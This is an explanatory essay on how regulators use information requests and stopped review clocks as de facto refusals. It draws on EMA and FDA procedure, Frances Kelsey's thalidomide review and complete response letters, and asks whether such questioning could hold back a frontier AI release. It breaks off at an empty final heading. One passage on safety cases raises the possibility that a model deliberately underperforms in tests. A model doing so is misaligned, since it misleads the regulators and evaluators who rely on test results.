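# Delay by questioning: how information requests and stopped review clocks can work as a refusal, and whether they could hold back an AI release

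## How a question can take the place of a refusal

Delay by questioning lets a regulator hold back a product, a building project or a merger without deciding against it. The regulator asks the applicant for more information, which pauses the deadline for its own decision until the answers arrive. If the questions go on long enough, the applicant may run out of money or patience and give up. Officials sometimes intend that result, but they may also just want the answers.

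The pattern occurs in drug approval, nuclear reactor licensing, merger review and the permitting of dams and pipelines. Since 2023 it has also appeared in dealings between governments and AI companies, including those that build frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. These companies often face a weak regulator, meaning one that lacks the legal power, staff or political backing to refuse outright. But they release a new model every few months, so even a short delay might matter to them, if questions alone can cause one.

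People have long suspected officials of delaying on purpose. *Agency Delays* (Sant'Ambrogio, 2011), a study of slow decisions by US federal agencies, cites Richard Barke's 1984 argument that regulatory delay is sometimes a "deliberate device for affecting regulatory decisions". Most of the causes Sant'Ambrogio then lists are more ordinary, such as competing priorities, bad management and too little money.

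### One application, from filing to decision

Suppose a company wants to sell a new heart drug, and the regulator works roughly as the European Medicines Agency (EMA) does when it assesses medicines for the European Union. According to EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*, an EMA assessment takes up to 210 "active" days, with one or two interruptions while the company answers questions. The company's application might go as follows.

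| Date | What happens | Review clock |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The company submits its application | Not started |
| 1 February 2027 | The regulator finds the file complete and accepts it | Day 0 |
| 1 June 2027 | The regulator sends a list of questions | Stops at day 120 |
| 1 September 2027 | The company answers | Restarts at day 120 |
| 31 October 2027 | The regulator sends a shorter list of open points | Stops at day 180 |
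| 30 November 2027 | The company answers | Restarts at day 180 |
| 30 December 2027 | The regulator decides | Day 210 |

The review clock is the period within which the regulator should decide, whether it is set by law or only by a performance goal. In this example it starts at acceptance, so the three weeks of checking in January do not count. The list of 1 June is an information request, a formal demand that the applicant supply further data, documents or analysis. It triggers a clock-stop, which EMA's *Clock stop* defines as an official halt in the evaluation while the applicant prepares its responses. The evaluation resumes once the applicant has sent them. The decision comes 332 days after acceptance, and the regulator spends 122 of those days waiting for the company. If the regulator had asked nothing, its 210 days would have ended on 30 August.

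If the regulator instead asks on 31 October for a new clinical trial that will take two years, the clock stays at day 180 during the trial, and the regulator still has 30 days left when the results arrive. It has not missed a deadline, which matters legally in the United States, where courts generally compel prompt action once an agency misses a statutory deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Agencies and Claims of Unreasonable Delay*.

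In the spring of 2028 the company runs short of money and withdraws its application. Withdrawal is the applicant's own decision, and applicants often make it when they expect a refusal. A formal refusal is a reasoned decision to reject the application, and the applicant can usually challenge it. The heart drug never receives one, but the outcome is a de facto refusal because the drug stays off the market without anyone having decided whether it is safe.

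(EMA's real clock-stops are much shorter, usually three months for the first and one month for the second. Their maximum length depends on how long the applicant expects to need, and the agency's committee has to agree to it.)

### What silence means

The effect of a question depends on the default outcome, which is what happens if the regulator says nothing. ACA-Europe, an association of the European Union's highest administrative courts, distinguishes a positive model, in which the law treats a request as granted unless the authority refuses it in time, from a negative model, in which the law treats silence as a refusal. Most legal systems use both.

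France applies the positive model widely, with exceptions. Service-Public's *Rule of silence equals agreement (SVA)* gives the example of an authority that receives a complete application on 1 June 2026 and does not reply, in which case the applicant has an implied acceptance on 1 August. Because the example depends on the application being complete, an official who can point to a missing document has grounds to argue that the two months have not begun.

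American merger control has a permissive default too. The merging companies notify the government and then wait under a standstill, a legal ban on selling, releasing or closing a deal while a review is under way. Once the waiting period expires, they are free to close, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An agency with doubts must therefore act before then, and it can do so by sending an information request known as a Second Request. Petrizzi and Johnson, both of the FTC, explain that the request stops the first waiting period and gives the agency another, typically of 30 days, which begins only after the companies have substantially complied. By the end of that second period, the agency must decide whether to ask a court to block the deal. US drug law had a similar default when the application for thalidomide arrived in 1960. Approval followed automatically after 60 days unless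 the government objected.

Under rules like these, a regulator can gain time by asking a question. The extra time is limited because the merging companies can start the last 30 days themselves by answering, and after that the agency needs a case that will convince a judge.

Where a regulator's silence means the applicant may not proceed, the same question delays the applicant. The heart drug cannot go on sale until the regulator approves it, so the regulator is under no legal pressure to hurry, while the company keeps paying its staff and lenders. Some legal systems ease this problem by treating a long silence as a rejection that the applicant can challenge in court. Without that rule, the applicant has no permission and no decision to challenge.

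In a third situation, the company needs nobody's permission to release its product, and before the release the regulator can only ask questions. There is no application, no standstill and no review clock to stop. Even if the regulator sends forty questions the day before, the company may release anyway and answer later. The questions still take up lawyers' and engineers' time, and the answers may become evidence for a fine or an order if the regulator can impose one. If it cannot, the company's reasons to wait are its reputation and its wish to stay on good terms with the government. The European Union's oversight of frontier models is closer to this situation than to drug approval.

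### Why ask instead of refusing

Formally refusing an application takes a regulator a lot of work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may refuse a new drug application only for one of the twenty reasons listed in eCFR's *Refusal to approve an NDA*, which range from inadequate factories to untrue statements. The agency must first have sent the applicant a letter explaining why it cannot approve the application as it stands. If the applicant then asks for a hearing, and the FDA finds that one of the twenty reasons applies, the agency gives notice of an opportunity for that hearing. A neighbouring provision of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the notice to state the reasons for the action and the proposed grounds. If the applicant does not ask for a hearing, it receives only the letter, and the FDA does not formally refuse the application.

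A reasoned decision also gives the applicant something to appeal. In the European system, a company that disagrees with the committee's opinion has 15 days to request a re-examination. EMA then appoints a different pair of lead assessors, who have up to 60 active days to review the disputed points. The company has this right only once the committee has issued an opinion, so it cannot use it to challenge a list of questions.

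Sant'Ambrogio's history of American greenhouse-gas rules illustrates the difference between refusing and delaying, although the agency in that case was putting off a regulation rather than an approval. The Environmental Protection Agency took four years to answer a petition asking it to limit emissions from new cars. In 2003 it denied the petition, saying that it had no jurisdiction and that the time was wrong in any case. The denial gave opponents a decision to challenge, and the case reached the Supreme Court, which in 2007 ordered the agency to re-examine the matter. The agency then delayed again, leaving the decision to the next administration, which reversed course in December 2009. Courts judge delay itself by factors that Gavoor and Platt (2025) call malleable and increasingly ineffective.

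Until 2003, a group of five EU member states, the European Commission or both held up every pending approval of a genetically modified product. They never formally adopted a ban, so a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel called the moratorium "de facto", according to a summary by InforMEA, an environmental law portal. The panel classed the moratorium as a procedural decision to delay the final decisions, so it was not the kind of health measure that WTO rules require governments to base on a risk assessment. The EU still lost because the panel found that it had breached its duty to avoid undue delay, both through the general moratorium and in its handling of 24 of the 27 products at issue, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a document from the Office of the US Trade Representative. A de facto refusal can therefore escape the requirement for scientific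 grounds and still be unlawful because it takes too long.

Sant'Ambrogio notes that agencies also stall when their staff disagree or when they fear the political cost of a decision, and that a desperate industry may persuade the legislature to cut the agency's funds or change its mandate. After American road-safety officials proposed in 1969 that cars should carry passive restraints such as airbags, car makers fought the rule in court and in Congress. They won an amendment that moved the law's emphasis from new safety technology to recalls of defective cars. An agency that refuses a popular product risks similar treatment. If it asks for one more study instead, it can tell the company that approval is still possible and tell worried citizens that the product is not on sale.

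### When the file really is incomplete

These motives prove little, because a regulator acting in good faith would send many of the same letters. At EMA, for example, two teams assess a new medicine independently, other committee members review their reports, and the committee adopts a list of questions. A second list usually follows by day 180, so two rounds of questions and two clock-stops are normal.

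The applicant may also want the pause, even when the regulator appears from outside to be holding up the application. Citeline's *EMA Says No To Extending Clock-Stops For Immature Marketing Applications* reports that companies have been filing with very early results and then requesting longer clock-stops so that they can add new data as it arrives, and that EMA is trying to discourage this.

Even a strict regulator may ask for more information because it seems kinder than refusing. Insufficient information about safety is one of the FDA's twenty grounds for refusal, so the agency could start moving towards rejecting an application that contains too little. Asking first gives the company a chance to repair the application. Other delays aren't deliberate. Sant'Ambrogio reports that the average wait for a decision on American citizenship rose from about six months in 2003 to fifteen in 2008,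 and a backlog can explain such a wait without any hidden refusal. More time can also produce a better decision, which is how Sant'Ambrogio judges whether a delay is worth its drawbacks.

### Telling a stall from an honest question

The motive behind a question is usually hidden, so it is better to examine the question itself. A useful benchmark is FDA's *Developing and Responding to Deficiencies in Accordance with the Least Burdensome Provisions* (2022), non-binding guidance on how the agency's reviewers should write information requests about medical devices. It covers much of the same material as four tests that apply to regulators generally.

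1. Does the question bear on the decision? American law allows the FDA to request only the minimum information necessary to decide on a device, and under the guidance a supervisor checks each letter for relevance before it goes out. The company may reply that an issue does not affect the decision. A regulator that must rule on safety and asks about pricing fails this test easily, but few cases are so plain, since almost any fact about a product can bear on its safety somehow.

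2. Could the regulator have asked earlier? If the list of 31 October concerns a table in the heart drug's original file, the regulator has had that table for nine months. A late question is fair if it arises from the company's answers or from evidence that has only just appeared.

3. Does an adequate answer end the matter? The FDA reserves "major" deficiencies for problems that would rule out approval if they stayed unresolved, and tells its staff not to send a formal letter over minor points alone. The guidance does not promise that good answers will bring approval. Still, a regulator that receives a full answer and then opens a new subject, several times over, is behaving as if no answer would do.

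4. Does the regulator say what would satisfy it? The FDA wants each request to acknowledge what the company has sent, name the specific problem, explain how it affects the decision and state exactly what the agency needs, with alternatives where they exist. "Please provide further evidence of safety" fails. A request for six-month liver results in patients over 65, or a reason why the three-month results suffice, passes.

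An overworked reviewer can fail all four tests without meaning to delay anyone. Relevance, the first test, is probably the weakest, because a reviewer who does want to delay can keep finding relevant questions to ask for years. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation when a reviewer repeatedly raises new subjects after getting full answers and never says what would be enough.

Information requests are easier to explain when the applicant submits a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer might claim that a frontier model gives no serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. That claim would depend on others: that the tests revealed everything the model can do, that its safeguards hold against determined users, and that the company would notice misuse in time. Each of these claims rests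 on evidence, which in turn rests on assumptions.

A regulator that rejects the case must say which step fails and why the failure matters, then defend that view against engineers who know the system far better than its own staff do. Questioning the case is easier, because the regulator only has to find a step that looks poorly supported. "How do you know the model did not underperform in the tests?" takes a minute to write and could take months to answer. It is a good question, but there may be no agreed method for answering it, and then even an honest regulator cannot say what would satisfy it.

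## Thalidomide at the FDA, 1960 to 1962

The clearest success of delay by questioning is the American review of thalidomide, a sedative that the West German company Chemie Grünenthal put on sale in 1957. If a woman took it early in pregnancy, her child might be born without arms or legs, or with a damaged heart. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*, a historical study, puts the number of children harmed at about 5,000 in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide. The FDA found seventeen in the United States. The agency never refused the drug, but kept it off general sale there by telling the applicant for more than a year that its application was incomplete.

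### The sixty-day rule

The *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) made drug approval automatic sixty days after filing. The government could postpone approval in writing, but only until the 180th day.

The FDA was a weak regulator mainly because it had few staff. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who handled the thalidomide application, recalls in *Autobiographical Reflections* that about a dozen medical officers reviewed new drugs, some of them half-time. They worried that a drug might reach the market by accident because nobody had noticed that sixty days had passed, which she understood had happened once.

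The 1938 Act let the FDA refuse a drug without proving it unsafe, although popular accounts, including the Scientific American podcast transcript *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, often say otherwise. The FDA could refuse a drug if the company's tests were inadequate, if they failed to show that the drug was safe, or if the agency had too little information to tell. But it first had to notify the company and offer it a hearing, and it had to issue its order before the application took effect. The company could then appeal to a federal court.

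Declaring the application incomplete was far easier. The sixty days ran from filing, and the FDA held that it could not file an incomplete application. According to *Remarks of the Honorable John E. Fogarty* (1962), a speech by the congressman whose subcommittee handled health spending, this "technicality" held up a clearance that would otherwise have come automatically within 60 to 180 days. The company had to send more material, and a new sixty-day period began.

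This was more powerful than an EMA clock-stop, because it reset the FDA's clock to zero. The 180-day limit never applied, because it ran from the date of filing and the application had not been filed. If the FDA had accepted the thalidomide application on the day the company submitted it, the 180 days would have ended on 11 March 1961, more than eight months before the German manufacturer withdrew the drug.

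The method depended on what "filing" meant, and applicants disputed the FDA's reading. In *Durovic v. Richardson*, a case about a supposed cancer drug called Krebiozen, the applicants submitted their papers on 15 April 1954. Forty days later the government replied that the application was incomplete in two respects and could not be filed. The applicants argued that it had taken effect anyway after 60 days, or 180 at most. The court accepted that it would have taken effect if filing simply meant receipt.

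Kelsey therefore did not invent this method of delay. According to Scientific American, her friend Barbara Moulton, a former FDA officer, described it to her as a loophole that nobody mentioned to newcomers. Kelsey describes a more routine practice, in which a reminder came on the fifty-ninth day of every application to make sure that a letter had gone out if anyone had concerns. Reviewers had to list the deficiencies precisely. Any one of the three specialists on an application could hold it up, and the letter needed only the medical officer's signature.

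### What Kelsey asked, and what Merrell answered

The William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati held the American rights to thalidomide and submitted its application to the FDA on 12 September 1960 (Warsh, 2018, *Frances Oldham Kelsey, Thalidomide and the Quest for Good Science*). Frances Kelsey had joined the FDA six weeks earlier. Her supervisors gave her the application because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review.

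Kelsey's colleagues also found problems. Lee Geismar, a chemist who read German, caught mistakes in the translated documents. According to *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), a history by the Washington public broadcaster WETA, omissions also made it hard for Geismar to establish the drug's composition and strength. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, questioned how well the body absorbed the drug. If little of it was reaching the animals' blood, their ability to swallow huge doses without harm was weak evidence of safety. Kelsey thought many of the doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to studies.

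On 10 November 1960, one day before the sixty-day deadline, Kelsey wrote to Merrell that the application was incomplete. Her letter listed gaps in the animal and human studies and the lack of evidence on long-term safety. In mid-December Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, brought new data to Washington, but the data did not persuade her. The chemistry was still unsettled on 6 January 1961. That month Murray complained to her superiors and, according to Warsh, suggested that they find another reviewer.

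Kelsey then came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* of 31 December 1960, which had reached Washington weeks late. A Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, described four patients who had taken thalidomide every night for more than a year and had developed numbness, cramps and poor muscle control. When Murray telephoned on 23 February 1961, Kelsey waited for him to mention the letter. He did not, but when she asked, he admitted he had seen it. A week earlier, he had written urgently to the drug's British distributor about it. The distributor had been printing a warning on its labels since August 1960, before Merrell applied to the FDA.

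The FDA now wanted proof that the drug did not damage nerves. Murray travelled to Europe and reported that the problem was not very serious and might come from poor diet. Kelsey and her colleagues were unimpressed and asked Merrell to question the American doctors who had given the drug to patients for long periods. Kelsey believes these inquiries turned up several cases of nerve damage. In April the company shifted to arguing that thalidomide was safer than barbiturates, the standard sleeping pills, because it was much harder to die of an overdose. On 25 May Kelsey wrote that Merrell had apparently known of the nerve damage without disclosing it forthrightly, and Murray considered her letter slightly libellous.

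The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask about thalidomide's use in pregnancy. If a few months of the drug could injure an adult, it might also harm a fetus exposed for up to nine. Kelsey had studied the effects of quinine on embryos, and the FDA's paediatricians were already working on guidance about drugs in infancy and pregnancy. Merrell had only a study of women in late pregnancy, which the FDA considered too short. The company would not pay for another, but offered to print a warning on the label.

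In early September 1961 Merrell brought investigators to a conference with the FDA, and several of them thought the agency was being obstructive. The criticism stopped when someone asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, because nobody had the data. The FDA asked for case histories of women who had taken it throughout pregnancy. Murray replied that the drug was so widely used that any problem would already have shown up.

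On 30 November 1961 he telephoned to say that the German company was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application on 8 March 1962, which had the same effect as a refusal. As far as Kelsey knew, the FDA had not asked the company to withdraw it.

The number of times the clock restarted is less certain. According to WETA, Kelsey asked for more data every sixty days. ACSH, an American health advocacy group, counts five further applications after the first. Six sixty-day reviews would take up 360 of the 444 days between the first application and the German withdrawal, which is plausible if Merrell spent the other 84 days preparing its replies.

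Kelsey's questions look honest by most tests for telling a real question from a stalling tactic. They bore directly on safety, and she told the company what evidence would help. She asked about nerve damage because of a report that reached her after her first letter. She could perhaps have asked about pregnancy sooner, since pregnant women were likely to take a sedative. It is impossible to know whether a good answer would have ended the questioning, because Merrell never gave one.

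### Pressure, and the people behind Kelsey

Merrell had reasons to hurry. It had five tons of thalidomide in American warehouses, according to Warsh. It had also hoped to start selling before Christmas 1960, because the holidays were the best season for sedatives, and a second Christmas was approaching. In the spring and summer of 1961 its staff came to Washington in large numbers, telephoned as often as three times a week, and wrote to and visited Kelsey's superiors. "Most of the things they called me, you wouldn't print," she said later. Companies could lobby the FDA in those days, but Merrell "took it up a notch", the historian John Swann says in UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

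Warsh, following Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, points to the team around Kelsey and the new professional standards they applied. Newspapers left these out in 1962 when they presented her as one stubborn woman facing a powerful company. Kelsey made the same point as Warsh when she accepted her presidential medal on behalf of many federal workers. The three reviewers worked in separate branches, and she admitted they were not much of a team. But all three had found deficiencies, so Merrell could not solve its problem by discrediting one of them. Fogarty confirms that Kelsey's supervisors backed her.

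That support mattered because a superior could have ended the delay by replacing Kelsey with a more obliging officer or telling her to stop writing to the company. The application would then have taken effect sixty days later without anyone having to approve it. In a memo about company pressure, Kelsey warned that a reviewer might yield rather than quit.

### Why the delay worked

Kelsey recalled the FDA's objections to thalidomide as largely theoretical, based on the lack of evidence that it was safe. She had not discovered that it caused birth defects, and she was very surprised by the news from Germany. Merrell's answers had done little to settle whether the drug was safe. The decisive evidence came from countries where it was already on sale, while the FDA was still resetting the review clock.

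In April 1961 a law student in Hamburg, Karl Schulte-Hillen, had a son with shortened arms. His sister had given birth to a baby with similar malformations six weeks earlier. The condition normally affects fewer than one baby in 100,000. That summer he and Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician, advertised in newspapers and drove from house to house looking for other cases. They found an epidemic but could not at first explain it. In September another German doctor published a description of 27 affected babies, also without identifying the cause. Thalidomide came off the German market in November, less than three months after Merrell's conference with the FDA.

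The American delay could have helped German investigators find the cause of the birth defects sooner, because the United States was a large country where thalidomide was not on general sale. But some of them believed that Americans were taking it widely. Kelsey says that one investigator, H. Weicker, wrote to American medical centres asking about similar defects, and only Cincinnati, Merrell's home city, reported any. Weicker took the scarcity of American cases as a sign that thalidomide was not the cause, when it should have made him suspect the drug. Merrell, meanwhile, was treating the drug's success in Europe as proof of its safety.

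The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, disputes the usual lesson and sees no reason to think the FDA would never have approved thalidomide. It also quotes two drug researchers who doubt even the stricter law of 1962 would have kept the drug off the market, partly because laboratories did not commonly use the strain of rodent that would have revealed the defect.

Kelsey's account partly supports this view. By September 1961 people were discussing a label saying that the drug's safety in pregnancy was unknown. A pill sold with that label would still have reached women who did not yet know they were pregnant. If Merrell had satisfied the FDA about nerve damage that summer, the agency might well have allowed the drug to be sold. So luck played a large part, though the FDA only had to hold out until someone else found the defect.

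The delay also did patients little harm, because thalidomide was a sleeping pill and Americans could already buy others. Kelsey saw some merit in the overdose argument, since some people who swallow a bottle of pills hope someone will find them in time, but she did not think it outweighed what nobody yet knew about the drug. If the drug had treated a fatal disease, the same fourteen-month delay could have led to many deaths.

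### The tablets already in circulation

The FDA's letters kept thalidomide out of pharmacies, but doctors could still give it to patients because the 1938 Act exempted drugs intended solely for investigation by qualified experts. Merrell used this exemption to distribute more than 2.5 million tablets, according to HeinOnline's *The Thalidomide Tragedy* (2026). In *Thalidomide*, a report to his constituents, Congressman Udall (1962) wrote that 1,248 doctors had given the drug to more than 15,000 women, and that none of this was illegal. According to WETA, more than 20,000 Americans took it in total.

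The FDA knew of only a small part of this. When Kelsey asked for the names of the investigators, Merrell listed thirty or forty. Many of the other doctors were doing little research. Merrell had instructed its salesmen to tell them that approval was close and that they need not bother much with records, so the supposed research was closer to advance marketing. According to FDA records, one of Merrell's investigators had delivered deformed babies, but that did not alert the agency during its review.

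The same gap slowed the warning. On 5 December 1961 Merrell wrote to a limited group of doctors, including those named in its application. It did not contact everyone who had received the drug until 20 March 1962. The FDA assumed that the company had matters under control until April, when the heart specialist Helen Taussig returned from Germany with photographs and case histories. Kelsey visited her on 6 April, and five days later the agency asked Merrell for a full list of recipients. The list arrived on 25 April with more than a thousand names, and inspectors set out to visit everyone on it. On 20 July Merrell told the FDA that it had completed its recall.

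Of the seventeen American children the agency identified, Kelsey attributed about ten to tablets from Merrell's trials and the rest to tablets obtained abroad. She did not claim the count was complete. Some doctors had handed out the pills casually and kept poor records, and nobody knows how many pregnancies the drug ended. The FDA's delay kept thalidomide off the market but did not protect people from tablets given out in trials or obtained abroad, much as holding up an AI model's release would leave its developer free to use it internally.

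### The change of 1962

Congress had been arguing over drug reform for years when the *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story in July 1962. Opposition to reform collapsed, and the *Drug Amendments of 1962* became law on 10 October. They banned the sale of any new drug without an approval in effect. The U.S. Supreme Court (1973) described this as a change from applications taking effect automatically to "affirmative approval".

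Companies now also had to show by substantial evidence that a drug worked. The law tightened the exemption for investigational drugs. The government could demand animal test reports before human trials, proper records, and a signed promise from each investigator to supervise the patients and not pass the drug on. Doctors had to tell patients that a drug was experimental and get their consent, unless they judged this not feasible or against the patient's interests.

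The FDA still had 180 days from filing, or longer if the company agreed, to approve the application or offer a hearing on whether it could be approved. But if the FDA missed that deadline, the drug no longer went on sale automatically, and the company had to keep waiting.

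## The FDA today: review cycles, holds and letters short of refusal

The FDA has far more staff and legal power today than it had in Kelsey's day, and it no longer has to keep writing letters to hold a drug back. Even so, it seldom formally refuses one. When it has doubts, it usually tells the company what is wrong and lets the company decide whether to try again.

### Refusing to open the file

The FDA has 60 days to check whether an application is complete enough to review. If it isn't, the agency sends a refuse-to-file letter with its reasons. Kelsey similarly told Merrell in November 1960 that its application was incomplete, but a company today can "file over protest", asking the agency to review the application as it stands.

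The FDA rarely sends refuse-to-file letters. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, searched the FDA's internal database and found that the agency had refused to file 98 of 2,475 applications (4%) between 2008 and 2017. Companies resubmitted 53 of the 98, typically after about six months, and the FDA had approved 38 of those by July 2019. Another 37 applications had gone no further, in most cases more than six years after the letter. Some of those companies may have lost interest for commercial reasons, but the outcome was still in effect a refusal. Four applicants insisted on a full review despite the letter, and none of them won approval.

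Most of the reasons in the letters were scientific, such as missing data on safety, effectiveness or manufacturing. In about a quarter of the letters, the FDA noted that it had raised a point before the company applied and that the company had not acted on it. Those companies had little reason to complain that the question came late. But Chahal and colleagues worked at the FDA and studied only its side of the correspondence.

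### Goal dates and the complete response letter

Once the FDA has accepted an application, it works towards a goal date for its decision. Goal dates come from an agreement with industry, renewed every five years since 1992, under which drug companies pay fees and the agency promises to decide faster. In 2008 the agency aimed to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. No law requires the agency to meet these dates. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the ten or six months now begin after the 60-day filing check.

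FDA reviewers send information requests throughout the review, but the clock keeps running while the company prepares its answers. However, if the company submits a large amount of new data or analysis, the FDA may class it as a major amendment and add three months to the goal date. A probing question late in the review can therefore give the agency more time, provided the company answers it at length.

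Suppose the company with the heart drug also applies to the FDA on 11 January 2027. The filing check ends on 12 March, and the goal date is 12 January 2028. In November the reviewers ask about liver damage. The company sends a long new analysis in December, and the goal date moves to 12 April 2028.

On that day the FDA can send a complete response letter instead of approving or refusing the drug. It does this when a full review has shown that it cannot approve the application in its present form. The letter ends the review cycle and counts as meeting the FDA's goal. The company may then correct the problems and resubmit, withdraw, or ask for a hearing. If it resubmits, a new cycle begins, with a goal of two months for minor corrections and six for larger ones.

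The goal date therefore forces the FDA to give an answer, which need not be an approval. The statute's 180-day limit does not help the company either, because under the Code of Federal Regulations a company that receives a complete response letter is treated as having agreed to extend that limit until it acts on the letter. If the company does nothing for a year, the FDA may treat the application as withdrawn.

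### How the cases end

*Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) followed 302 drugs with new active ingredients and found that half were not approved on their first application. The drugs' makers first applied between October 2000 and September 2012, and the sample excluded seven applications that companies withdrew before the FDA acted.

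| Outcome by 30 June 2013 | Drugs |
|---|---|
| Approved in the first cycle | 151 |
| Approved in the second cycle | 55 |
| Approved in the third cycle | 13 |
| Approved in a later cycle | 3 |
| Resubmitted but not approved | 16 |
| Not resubmitted for the same use | 64 |

The FDA eventually approved 222 of the drugs, or 73.5%. For the 71 that needed more than one cycle, the median delay after the first unsuccessful decision was 435 days, and the longest was about six and a half years. With the median delay, the heart drug would reach the market on 21 June 2029 instead of 12 April 2028.

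Of 87 resubmissions, 71 were approved. Most of the drugs that never reached the market were not resubmitted. The study probably overstates how many drugs were never resubmitted, because a company that applied in the summer of 2012 had only a few months to fail, fix its application and resubmit before the count ended. Still, a complete response letter can keep a drug off the market permanently without a formal refusal.

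The letters also seem to have separated stronger drugs from weaker ones. Problems with effectiveness affected 76% of the drugs that were never approved but only 39% of those approved late. Just over half the drugs in each group had safety problems, so many companies managed to settle the FDA's doubts about safety. No company did so for the 11 drugs that had higher death rates in trials than the treatments they were compared with, and keeping those drugs off the market probably protected patients. The case for delay is weaker for the 23 drugs that the FDA found satisfactory on safety and effectiveness but held up over manufacturing or labelling.

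An application can receive several complete response letters. *An Evaluation of US Food and Drug Administration's Program*, a study of how the agency registers HIV drugs for use in poorer countries, found that 95 of 260 applications received at least one. Twenty received at least three, and one received six. The most frequent reasons were manufacturing and chemistry, and a factory that fails inspection twice can lead to two letters.

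### Medical devices on hold

The FDA's review clock does stop for medical devices. Many reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The manufacturer may not start selling the device until the FDA agrees.

The agency aims to decide within 90 days. If a reviewer finds serious gaps, usually in the first 60 days, the FDA sends an additional information letter and puts the submission on hold. The manufacturer then has 180 days to send a complete answer, and a partial one does not restart the clock. After 180 days the FDA considers the submission withdrawn, and a manufacturer that still wants to sell the device must apply again and pay another fee.

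Days on hold do not count towards the FDA's 90-day goal. If the FDA sends its letter on day 60, the manufacturer answers 170 days later and the agency clears the device 30 days after that, the review has taken 90 FDA days and 260 total days. The FDA has met its goal, although the manufacturer has waited more than eight months. The agreement on device fees therefore also sets a goal for average total time, including holds, and the agency and the industry share responsibility for meeting it.

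The 180-day limit keeps a submission from lingering for years, but it also means that the FDA's choice of question can end it. A manufacturer can answer a request for a bench test within the limit. If the FDA asks for a clinical study that takes nine months, the manufacturer must give up and start again, and the record will show a withdrawal rather than a refusal. Such a request may be reasonable if the device is risky. The FDA's 2022 guidance on deficiencies, which tells reviewers to ask only for what they need to make a decision, matters most in cases like this.

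### What companies leave out

For most of their history, complete response letters were confidential, and the public learned of them only if the company chose to say something. For *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), Lurie, Chahal and colleagues, all FDA employees, split 61 letters from August 2008 to June 2013 into separate statements and looked for the same points in the companies' press releases.

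Companies issued no press release about 11 of the letters, and for another 13, the release matched nothing in the letter. Press releases included 93 of the 687 statements in the letters, or 14%. The FDA asked for a new clinical trial in 32 letters, and companies disclosed 19 of those requests. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who had taken the drug, but only one company mentioned this.

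Secrecy on this scale makes it very hard for outsiders to recognise a stall. A company can tell investors that the FDA has raised a minor point or keeps changing its mind, and the agency cannot publish the letter to correct the claim. The same secrecy would also help a regulator that really was inventing new objections. Refuse-to-file letters are even less visible. Chahal and colleagues found that companies had disclosed only 16 of 103, none of them in full.

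An FDA task force proposed publishing complete response letters in 2010. According to Gaffney's *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected* (2015), companies objected that the letters contained confidential commercial information. Scott Gottlieb, a later FDA commissioner, gave a more practical reason for not publishing them. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* quotes him as saying that blacking out the confidential passages would take too many staff.

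The agency changed course in July 2025 and posted more than 200 letters. But all of them concerned drugs it had since approved, and most were already public, as Eglovitch (2025) pointed out in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*. A release in September 2025 was more useful for studying de facto refusals because its 89 letters concerned pending or withdrawn applications. The FDA also promised then to publish future letters promptly after sending them.

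The FDA has not kept that promise consistently. In April 2026 it stopped publishing the letters after a law firm, acting for an unnamed drug company, petitioned it to give companies more say in what it disclosed. In July the FDA confirmed the pause and then posted 14 letters within days, according to Fierce Biotech (2026). *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that the agency appeared to have stopped again by 12 November. A fixed publication deadline would make such pauses easier to notice, and *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) describes researchers who have proposed one.

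### Do deadlines make drugs less safe?

If delay protects patients, drugs approved in a rush should cause more harm. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested this in a March 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a goal date with drugs it had approved at other times, and counted how many later had serious safety problems. They defined these as withdrawal from the market or a "black box" warning, the most severe kind on an American drug label.

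The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published corrected figures in July. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had such problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black box warnings, but argued in a 151-page memo that the FDA's own records had also missed many.

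The corrected percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few misclassified warnings could change the result considerably. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that deadlines cause decisions to pile up just before them, and again linked time pressure to later safety problems. The FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued in *Time Enough for Safety* that the analysis contained errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they used cleaner data and accounted for those explanations, they found no robust or statistically significant link.

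It is easier to accept that decisions bunch near the deadline than that the deadline causes harm. Difficult applications take longer to review, so they are more likely to reach the deadline, and a drug that is difficult to review may also be riskier. It is also unclear whether another three months of questions would have uncovered the problems. Some side effects are so rare that they emerge only after a drug is in wide use, and Kelsey's questions did not uncover thalidomide's worst effect.

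### Complaints in 2025 and 2026

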